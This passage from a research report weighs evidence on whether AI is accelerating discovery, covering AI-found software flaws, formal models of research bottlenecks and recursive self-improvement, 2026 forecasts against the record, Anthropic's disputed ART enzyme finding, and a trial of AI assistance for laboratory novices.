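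The time it takes to fix a flaw depends partly on who maintains the program. SQLite's developers fixed Big Sleep's first find the same day, whereas maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of Claude Mythos Preview's finds by April 2026. Most of the rest were probably still waiting for Anthropic's reviewers, who check reports before the company sends them to maintainers.

AI can speed up repair by writing the patch, as AISLE's system did for half of the flaws it found in OpenSSL. Maintainers still have to review each patch, because a bad one can break the program or create a new flaw. Users then have to install the patch, and until they do, they may be in more danger than before, because attackers can study the published fix to find the flaw.

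### More code and more papers

Ordinary software development shows a similar difference between output and use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At the top of that range, developers did roughly twice as much coding per release as before. Some of the extra work may have gone into larger or better releases. Some may also have been held up until people could review and test it, or have added features that few users wanted.

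Studies of scientific papers also find more output among AI users. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) examined about two million preprints and estimated which authors had started using language models. These authors posted about a third more papers on arXiv than similar authors who had not, and over 50% more on two other preprint sites. The quality of the writing also became a less reliable guide to the quality of the research, which makes it less useful to editors deciding what to read first. Papers with more complex language were more likely to pass peer review if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were probably written with it.

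A study of 41 million papers by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026) suggests that AI can benefit individual scientists while narrowing science as a whole. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics they collectively studied was about 5% smaller. The study covers AI tools of every kind, including many older than chatbots. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, so AI probably did not cause the whole difference in output.

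### Could AI slow science?

In 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that AI may slow scientific progress. They noted that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. They compared producing papers faster to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at the toll booth.

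They describe several ways in which more papers could mean less progress:

- Scientists can read only so many papers, so as the number grows they rely more on work that is already well known, and new ideas go unnoticed.
- Universities reward output they can count, which encourages safe projects that lead quickly to a paper.
- AI tools are easier to use than to understand. Mistakes in applying machine learning had already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields before chatbots became common.
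- A model that predicts well can keep a wrong theory in use, because researchers feel less need to replace it.

The historical evidence is disputable because nobody has a good measure of scientific progress. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that one popular citation-based measure does not count AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as a breakthrough. They also accept that AI could help if people used it to find errors.

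Machine-checked proofs are a good test of their argument, because they make it much easier to find out whether a result is correct. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that anyone who wants to check what OpenAI claimed in its August results can read 12 formal statements instead of 249 pages. OpenAI withdrew three papers from its October release for errors within about a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and none of the three had a Lean proof. AI is also finding mistakes in proofs written in ordinary language, as OSVerify did in the OpenAI papers it examined. With both kinds of checking, the number of mathematics papers could grow rapidly without a similar rise in undetected errors.

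Lean does much less to reduce the attention that proofs need from mathematicians, because it can accept a proof that nobody has understood. Terence Tao has warned that releasing AI results in bulk could harm mathematics. Mathematicians can rely on a theorem's statement if they only want to use it, but somebody has to understand the proof to adapt its method to another problem. That understanding is the slower step Narayanan and Kapoor mean.

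Their argument is stronger in the natural sciences. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, explain that a Lean-based approach cannot work for science in general, because scientists have no agreed set of axioms to prove their claims from. Even the leading theories of quantum mechanics and gravity are inconsistent with each other. Researchers have to test a claim about a drug or a material by experiment, and AI can suggest hypotheses much faster than laboratories can test them. Mistakes can also waste researchers' time. Cornelio and colleagues cite early reports of arsenic-based life, which other scientists spent years failing to reproduce.

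Checking results can be hard even in computing, where an experiment may need only a computer. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Publishing these would take developers little effort, so part of the delay in checking AI research comes from how people report it rather than from limits on what AI can do.

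## Models linking AI discoveries to faster progress

Whether AI discoveries speed up overall progress depends on what was limiting it. Researchers have studied this with three kinds of formal model. In apple-picking models, AI quickly finds the ideas within its reach and then finds few more. In bottleneck models, AI speeds up one part of research, but the other parts limit the overall gain. In feedback models, AI discoveries improve AI itself, so each round of discovery can make the next one faster. All three effects can occur together, but they would produce different patterns in the record of progress.

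### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the undiscovered ideas in a field to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, but they pick slowly. An AI system picks faster but can reach only a share λ of the apples. The share of ideas that remains is

λe^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ)e^(−hH)

where H and A are the amounts spent on people and on AI, and h and a are the rates at which each finds ideas. The first term covers ideas that both can reach, and the second covers ideas that only people can reach.

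Suppose that λ = 0.6, a = 5 and h = 1. People working without AI need to spend about 0.69 units to find half the ideas. AI alone takes about 0.36, because 0.6e^(−5 × 0.36) + 0.4 is about 0.5. But the share of ideas left to find never falls below 0.4, however much one spends on AI.

The cheapest plan is to start with AI and return to people once a little more spending on either would find equally many ideas. That happens when spending on AI reaches

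(1/a) ln[λ(a − h) / ((1 − λ)h)]

With these figures the answer is (ln 6)/5, or about 0.36. At that point half the ideas remain, and AI can reach only a fifth of them. AI searches five times as fast as people, but people can reach all of them, so the two are equally productive.

In this model, AI gives progress a one-time boost. It saves about a third of a unit of spending, whether the goal is to find half of the ideas or 99% of them. Afterwards, people find the same proportion of the remaining ideas per unit of spending as they did before. Spending another 0.36 units on the same AI system would reduce the share of ideas still to be found only from 50% to about 42%.

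A better system brings another jump. If the next one worked at the same speed but could reach 80% of the original ideas, spending 0.36 on it would cut the remaining share from 50% to 25%. Its returns would then fall too. Cunningham and Shetty expect the overall record to look smoother, because developers release new systems often and people also use AI as an assistant. The model leaves out the possibility that human discoveries bring new ideas within AI's reach.

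The size of each jump is uncertain. In one passage, Cunningham and Shetty compare what AI agents could add to a well-studied optimisation problem in March 2026 to about a week of professional work. In another, they compare it to about a month.

They also quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had been very good at exploring the long tail of Erdős problems and solving the easiest. At the time, people had solved about 50 with AI's help, and about 600 remained. Tao compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres high, higher than any person. In a mountain range, these machines soon reach the top of every low wall, and a better machine may reach the top of a few more. He added that AI tools either succeed or fail, and have been bad at making the partial progress that mathematicians usually build on.

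Weak discoveries fit the low-hanging fruit model well. A system that applies known methods quickly and widely, but rarely invents new ones, would clear a backlog of neglected questions and then slow down. However, "low-hanging" here means whatever AI can find, which may differ from what a specialist would find easy. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture was a strong discovery, and it was evidently within AI's reach. This makes the model hard to refute, since one can call anything AI finds low-hanging afterwards. Its testable claim is that returns from any one system soon fall.

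AI systems may find discoveries steadily less likely as they get harder, instead of being unable to make any beyond a fixed level of difficulty. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models this for systems that propose ideas, check them and learn from the ones they accept. If the chance that an attempt produces the nth easiest discovery is proportional to 1/n^α, with α above 1, the number of attempts needed to make D different discoveries grows in proportion to D^α. With α = 2, making twice as many discoveries takes four times as many attempts.

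Avestimehr and colleagues also show that checking has to improve as the easy discoveries run out. Suppose a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers. If 100 of every 1,000 answers are new and correct, it also accepts about nine wrong ones. If only five are new and correct, it accepts about ten wrong ones, so most of the answers it accepts are wrong. Formal proof largely avoids this problem.

### Bottlenecks and weak links

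Suppose AI makes a share s of the work in a research project k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If s is 0.5 and k is 10, the project goes about 1.8 times as fast. Raising k to 1,000 brings the factor to just under 2, and no value of k can raise it above 2. A mathematician who spends six months finding a proof and six months checking, writing and explaining it will still need six months for the second part if AI finds the proof instantly.

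The formula can also be used to estimate a task's share of the work from measured results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found rises of up to 180% in coding but only 30% in software releases. Under the formula, these figures are consistent if coding makes up about 36% of the work behind a release. The estimate is rough because 180% is the top of a range.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, study the same problem for the whole economy. They call tasks weak links when output depends on all of them and a surplus of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far it can. If AI did tasks that account for a share s of costs, with unlimited productivity, output would grow by a factor of

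(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, this equals 1/(1 − s), the same ceiling as in the simpler formula. If AI takes over half the work by cost, output can at most double when σ is 0.5, rise by about 35% when σ is 0.3, and grow eightfold when σ is 0.75. When σ reaches 1, there is no ceiling. The claim that speeding up half of research can at most double its output therefore depends on how easily the sped-up work can substitute for the rest.

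Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the whole economy, including research. At that value, unlimited productivity in all the cognitive work that people could do remotely on a computer, about a third of the US economy, would raise output by just under a fifth. They also find that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth after 1950 if they had automated no further tasks from then on. For research, this suggests that making AI even faster at finding proofs matters less than automating the next slow step.

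Choosing what to work on may be one of those steps. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet no one is 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert a matrix quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, future growth depends heavily on how fast machines improve. If past patterns continue, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The figures are preliminary, and they rely on asking ChatGPT which tasks machines took over in each period, a measurement Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

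People can also move to the slowest parts of the work. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that if AI did 95% of the tasks in AI research, human researchers could give the remaining 5% about 20 times as much effort as they do now. This matches the formula's ceiling of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Moving people this way works only if they have the skills for the remaining tasks.

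Some models of science put no limit on how much progress can speed up when only one stage of research improves. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into asking questions, generating ideas, designing tests and carrying them out. They say that any of these stages can hold back the rest, but their basic formula multiplies the four productivities together. A tenfold improvement in generating ideas then makes science ten times as productive, even if testing doesn't improve. A formula with a limit seems more realistic for laboratory sciences, where a hypothesis produces no finding until somebody tests it.

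### When AI improves AI

Feedback models concern discoveries about AI itself, such as more efficient ways to train it. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI did all of this research on a fixed number of computers. In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers make AI twice as efficient, so the same computers can then run two AI researchers. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers it takes to double efficiency again each time.

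| | Papers needed for successive doublings | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows down | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Progress speeds up | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Ideas become harder to find in both cases. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before. If the second row continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, although physical limits would eventually stop this.

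Eth and Davidson state the general condition as r > 1, where r is the number of times AI software doubles in capability when the total research ever done on it doubles. They compared past software progress with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that r is probably above 1. Progress could be rapid for a while even if r is below 1. With an r of 0.7 and a starting doubling time of one month, AI software would improve about 30-fold in the first year.

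That condition applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, consider the present situation, in which people and AI share the work. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. In their model, AI progress accelerates by itself, without more staff or computers, if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

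1. The return to research, meaning the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
2. The proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one point on the index. Nobody has measured this directly.
3. The number of index points gained when algorithms become e (about 2.7) times as efficient. This is about 6.5.

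The missing number therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

The available evidence suggests a gain smaller than 15% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold rise in productivity, or about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the rise would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

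The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period, because it is self-reported and covers only human work, while AI research also needs computing power for experiments. The 15% threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. Putting that into their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. If research inputs were instead growing fivefold a year, the threshold would rise to about 23%. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

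Feedback loops can contain bottlenecks. Suppose the cost of training an AI system is split evenly between two processes and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the cost of training would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI progress could accelerate on easily checked tasks, such as mathematics and coding, well before it does on other work. In a version of Cunningham and Shetty's model where picking apples makes the robot taller, the robot keeps growing without human help only if there are enough apples just above its present reach.

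Economic growth can strengthen the loop, because higher output pays for more research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. Their disagreement with Jones and Tonetti depends more on how soon AI can take over the last few tasks than on how well it does the first ones. Growth is much slower in Jones and Tonetti's main simulation, largely because people keep doing some essential tasks for many decades.

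### Testing the models against the autumn of 2026

| Model | What we should observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple-picking | Extra spending on one AI system soon finds little, and a better system brings a new burst | One system keeps making discoveries at a steady cost |
| Bottleneck | Results pile up before a slow step, and final output rises much less | Final output rises as fast as the step that AI speeds up |
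| Feedback | Each AI system makes the next improvement easier, without more staff or computers | Gains shrink when staff and computers stop growing |

Epoch AI's test on Erdős problems is close to a direct test of apple-picking, because it held the AI system fixed while spending rose. GPT-6 Astra solved five conjectures, but 172 attempts at others failed. The four other models, given one attempt per conjecture, solved none. These results fit Cunningham and Shetty's model, which predicts falling returns on one system and a jump from one system to the next. The failures also fit the steadily rising costs in *NOVA*. If each of the 172 attempts had a 1% chance of success, all of them would still fail about 18% of the time, so GPT-6 Astra may have a small chance of solving these problems.

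OpenAI's October release, from a newer system, looks like another jump in capability. However, the company chose when to publish, and it may have spent more on the search than in earlier rounds. A better test would give Astra the same problems and budget. If Astra solved few of them, the newer system would be more capable, but if it solved most of them, OpenAI had mainly searched more widely.

Other autumn results match this account less well. About 100 of the October results are special cases of open problems, so AI now produces at least some of the partial progress that Tao found lacking. A person and an AI system together produced Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the apple-picking model covers only what each finds separately. If people and AI can together find ideas that neither could find alone, the model will underestimate the effect of AI.

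Mathematics also fits the bottleneck model, since AI now produces proofs faster than people can understand them. But the bottleneck can shift from one step to another. The Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, so checking its logic caused little delay.

The security data do not fit a low ceiling on how much AI can speed up progress. Microsoft has been shipping fixes at nearly five times its 2025 rate, and confirmed vulnerabilities in curl have risen about tenfold. If human effort had stayed the same, a tenfold rise would mean that AI had sped up at least 90% of the work that each flaw used to take. But the maintainers probably also worked harder, and Microsoft probably spent more. The result also depends on what counts as final output. If the aim is fewer successful attacks, there is little sign of progress, because the number of flaws that attackers used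 within a month of publication had barely changed by mid-2026.

The autumn's discoveries provide little evidence about whether AI can speed up its own progress, because a theorem about prime numbers doesn't make AI cheaper to train. The relevant discoveries are better training methods. Public contests show no clear acceleration in these, and companies keep much of their work on them private.

A clear acceleration in AI would not by itself confirm the feedback model. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even if each improvement takes more work, provided that more contributors work in parallel and share their results. Its criterion is that, over a series of systems, each one helps to produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to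 2025, and the stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Growth on that scale could speed up progress without help from AI.

AI companies could supply much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much these companies spend running AI for their own research. The best experiment would randomly vary research teams' staff and computing power, but it would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

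## Forecasts of faster progress compared with the record

Forecasters predict how large a change will be and when it will happen, so their predictions can be checked against events, whereas formal models show what would follow from certain assumptions. The largest forecasts cannot be checked until the 2030s, but the dates for several smaller ones have passed.

### What the forecasters predicted

In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That period begins only once there is "powerful AI", which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, can direct laboratory equipment, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early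 as 2026 or take much longer. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that it could be one or two years away, so by his own account the period had not yet begun. If powerful AI arrived in 2027, the period would end between 2032 and 2037.

Amodei, who used to work in biology, argues that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. Most of these discoveries are tools or techniques, such as CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that scientists adapted to edit genes. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests to him that skill limits the pace more than long experiments do. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. He doubts that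 it could fit 100 years of progress into one, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

In March 2025 Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, made a broader forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it is likely to produce a century's worth of technological development in less than a decade. According to Forethought's newsletter version of the paper, the acceleration may begin before the end of this decade.

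The forecast of faster progress rests on two trends. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount needed for a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. If AI and people contributed equally one year, total research effort would be about 13 times as large the next.

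The step from research effort to technology is weaker, because a 13-fold increase in thinking would not increase the number of laboratories or patients by as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly accept this, and expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

Other forecasts are far lower. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, discusses an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise economic output by only 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's rough reconstruction, language models could affect about 20% of tasks, and automation would be cost-effective for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. If productivity on these tasks rose by about 18%, total output would rise by about 0.8%. Erdil thinks the estimate is reasonable for a somewhat better version of current AI, but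 objects that it leaves out every task AI cannot yet do.

OpenAI made a more cautious forecast than Amodei or Forethought. In *AI progress and recommendations*, published on 6 November 2025, the company expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. It was "pretty confident" that systems would make more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, but added that it could be wrong.

### Forecasts that have come due

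The first part of OpenAI's forecast had come true before the company made it. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices, which already met the working definition of a strong discovery. The second part, for 2028, came true in mathematics more than a year and a half early, with the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture in May 2026. OpenAI did not say which fields it meant or what would count as significant. Most AI finds in software security are still small, so the 2028 forecast is still unresolved outside mathematics.

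OpenAI also aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI chose the goal and the measurements and judged the outcome itself, so the announcement is weaker evidence than a proof outsiders can check.

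Sceptics in early 2025 doubted that language models had discovered anything. *How much has discovery accelerated?* quotes Dwarkesh Patel, who found it puzzling in April 2025 that he knew of no such discovery, given that the models had memorised nearly every known fact. Strictly speaking, FunSearch had already produced one, its cap set of 2023. One could object that FunSearch's language model only made suggestions and its evaluator selected among them. That objection would also exclude AlphaEvolve, but not the model that wrote the whole unit-distance proof a year later.

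Cole Wyeth made a more precise claim. He accepted that language models could solve unfamiliar problems with standard methods, but thought they could not do novel research. In this report's terms, he thought they could make weak discoveries but not strong ones.

Abram Demski publicly asked for examples of insights from language models that had helped a scientific or mathematical project and did not seem to come from the training data. He thought such insights were plausible, though not certain, because a model that learns to predict text may combine scattered information into conclusions nobody has written down.

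One answer to Demski cited the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who had asked OpenAI's o1-pro model for ways to keep immune cells from becoming exhausted when attacking tumours. The model suggested that current therapies might stimulate the cells too often. Unutmaz was deeply impressed, but the person who passed on his report could not judge how new the idea was. Without a test, the idea did not yet count as a discovery under the working definition.

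Wyeth may have been right about the systems that existed when he wrote, but events in May 2026 showed that his view was wrong about language models in general.

In June 2025, *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, discussed a claim by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that top scientists were getting good and useful new ideas from the company's latest models. The commentary doubted that AI would provide an indisputable example of a new scientific discovery "any time soon". It expected the easiest successes to come in pure mathematics, where a computer can verify a theorem, and expected people to argue for years about how much credit the models deserved.

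He was right about mathematics and about credit, which people still dispute for the Jacobian counterexample and the Navier–Stokes result. He was probably wrong about the timing. The unit-distance disproof came 11 months later, and outside mathematicians checked and praised it. But he also described a higher standard, a new concept that people can grasp and build on, such as Darwin's theory of natural selection. No AI result so far is comparable to that.

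The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki erred in the other direction. According to *How much has discovery accelerated?*, he expected in August 2026 that AI would prove more than 1,000 conjectures a month, with the rate rising, and at least a million by the end of the year. About 99% of current mathematical questions would then have answers. Starting from 1,000 in August, the monthly number would have to grow more than fivefold each time to reach a million by December.

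Nothing close to this had happened by late November. OpenAI claimed full solutions to only about 6% of the problems behind its October release, and GPT-6 Astra failed on 63 of the 68 hard Erdős problems that Epoch AI chose. Nobody knows how many open questions mathematics contains, so nobody can check the 99% figure exactly, but it is almost certainly far too high. Naskręcki also predicted that people would understand few of the new results, and the record supports that prediction. Nobody had read the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis when the Lean community certified it.

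These forecasts were about what AI can discover, and nearly all the evidence for grading them comes from mathematics, so they are only an indirect test of Amodei's and Forethought's predictions about biology and technology as a whole.

### Would the results carry over to experimental science?

Mathematics and software have two advantages over most of technology. A computer can check many answers quickly, and nobody has to build or grow anything physical to produce an answer. Quick checking helps during training, when a program can mark millions of attempts, and afterwards, when users can generate many answers and discard the bad ones.

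Cunningham and Rush point out that a single number can rarely measure progress in science, and that where one can, solutions are usually easy to check. AI has an advantage in such fields, so the fields with the clearest data are a poor sample of technology as a whole.

Persuasion research fits this argument, because testing a claim there means running an experiment on people, and there is no clear case of an AI system making a discovery in the field. This is weak support, since nobody seems to have run a search in that field on the scale of OpenAI's 4,000 mathematical problems. Progress on the chess program Stockfish has not sped up even though changes to it are easy to check, so easy checking isn't sufficient for faster progress.

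Erdil argues that people have repeatedly misjudged future AI by assuming it would be a better version of existing AI. In 2013 two researchers wrote that computers could do only tasks for which a programmer could specify the rules, and machine learning soon proved them wrong. A 2016 table of what AI could do left out programming and mathematics. Erdil expects scientific reasoning to be relatively easy to automate, because human brains are much less efficient at it than at seeing and moving.

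He also estimates when AI will match people, by asking how much computing power it would take to find a learning method as good as the brain's. He assumes that the answer lies between what developers have already used and a very high upper limit based on evolution, and that every tenfold step in between is equally likely to contain it. If developers' total use of computing power rises a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of at least 15 steps, which gives a chance of about 20%. He halves this to allow for possible errors in the model, then argues that 10% is too low because developers have shortcuts that evolution lacked. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are equally likely, for which there is little evidence.

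The unit-distance disproof supports Erdil to some extent. OpenAI says it built the model for general reasoning and did not train it specially for mathematics, which suggests that skill at reasoning can carry over from one subject to another. But as Amodei recognises, better reasoning does not remove the need for experiments. Researchers still have to wait for cells and animals to grow, and a theory cannot replace missing measurements.

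Amodei's answer is to run many projects at once. Suppose a project takes ten years, including four years of experiments that cannot run any faster. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take four years, making it 2.5 times as fast. A field that also ran four times as many projects at once could finish ten times as many each year. It would then need ten times as much laboratory work each year, unless AI also reduced the number of experiments per discovery.

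Amodei expects some reduction of this kind. He also thinks most major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so scientists could pursue them at the same time. For medicines, he expects trials to take about a year when a drug works very well, and cites the nine-month approval of the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19. Besides AI's intelligence, his forecast therefore depends on laboratory capacity and the quality of new drugs, and results in mathematics provide no evidence about either.

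### The disputed enzyme discovery

Biology offers a more direct test. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic published the first results from its new biology laboratory in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. Its scientists had asked Claude to search a DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. Anthropic estimates that this kind of analysis would take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

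While reading the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria, one agent found a pattern repeating at regular intervals next to the gene for one of these enzymes. Biologists first noticed CRISPR because of similar repeats. The company's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, explains that standard software could miss such a pattern because it sorts sequences only by features people have chosen in advance. An expert reading the DNA could notice other features, but not across billions of sequences.

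The team named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, and looked for signs that the repeats have a function. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that they first used data that other researchers published in 2022 on the RNA that bacteria produce while one of these viruses infects them. The repeats produced many small RNA molecules. Anthropic's scientists then put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and found small RNA molecules again. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these molecules, and nobody knows what ART does.

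Amodei wrote that ART might be a new mechanism for editing genes. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but preliminary, and said they do not demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, found the work "genuinely intriguing".

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen claimed his group had been studying the same system for four years. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says the team had been sharing its research with Claude. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper on the enzymes, and feared that Anthropic had used them to train later models. He also says his group found the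 RNA molecules more than a year earlier, using the same 2022 data.

Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. The enzyme was already known, and Anthropic claims only to have recognised the repeats beside it and the system they may form.

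If both accounts are true, Mestre's group and Claude found the same thing independently, as human and AI searchers did with some of the OpenSSL flaws. Claude's finding would still add to public knowledge, because Mestre had not published. But it would be a weak discovery, since specialists had already made it. If Mestre's drafts influenced the model, Claude deserves much less credit.

The case suggests that AI can find new things in biology when the data already exist. Even the first test relied partly on measurements that other people had made four years earlier. Finding out what ART does will take new experiments, and how long they take will be better evidence about Amodei's forecast than the 21-hour search. Getting from the known CRISPR repeats to gene editing took decades. ART could also turn out to have no practical use, even if biologists quickly come to understand it.

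### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people do physical laboratory work. They were concerned that language models that do well on written biology tests might help beginners acquire dangerous skills. Their experiment also bears on how far AI's success at computer-based tasks carries over to the laboratory.

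In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks, including growing cells, copying DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. The researchers taught participants safety but no laboratory methods, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models of the time, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

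| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (the main measure) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, four people succeeded with AI and five without, which is not a significant difference. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. For a more precise estimate, the researchers combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

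AI seemed to help people get started more than it helped them finish. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and the group successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the copying task. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the AI group found AI less helpful at the end than in the second week.

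The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on written tests did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in 2025. It is much weaker evidence about the pace of science, because the participants followed established procedures instead of looking for anything new, and the models were a year older than those used to make the discoveries of 2026. Professional biologists already have the practical skills the participants lacked, so they might gain more from AI's help with planning and analysis. A much better test of the forecasts for biology would be a randomised trial that measures how many confirmed findings working research groups produce with and without current models.
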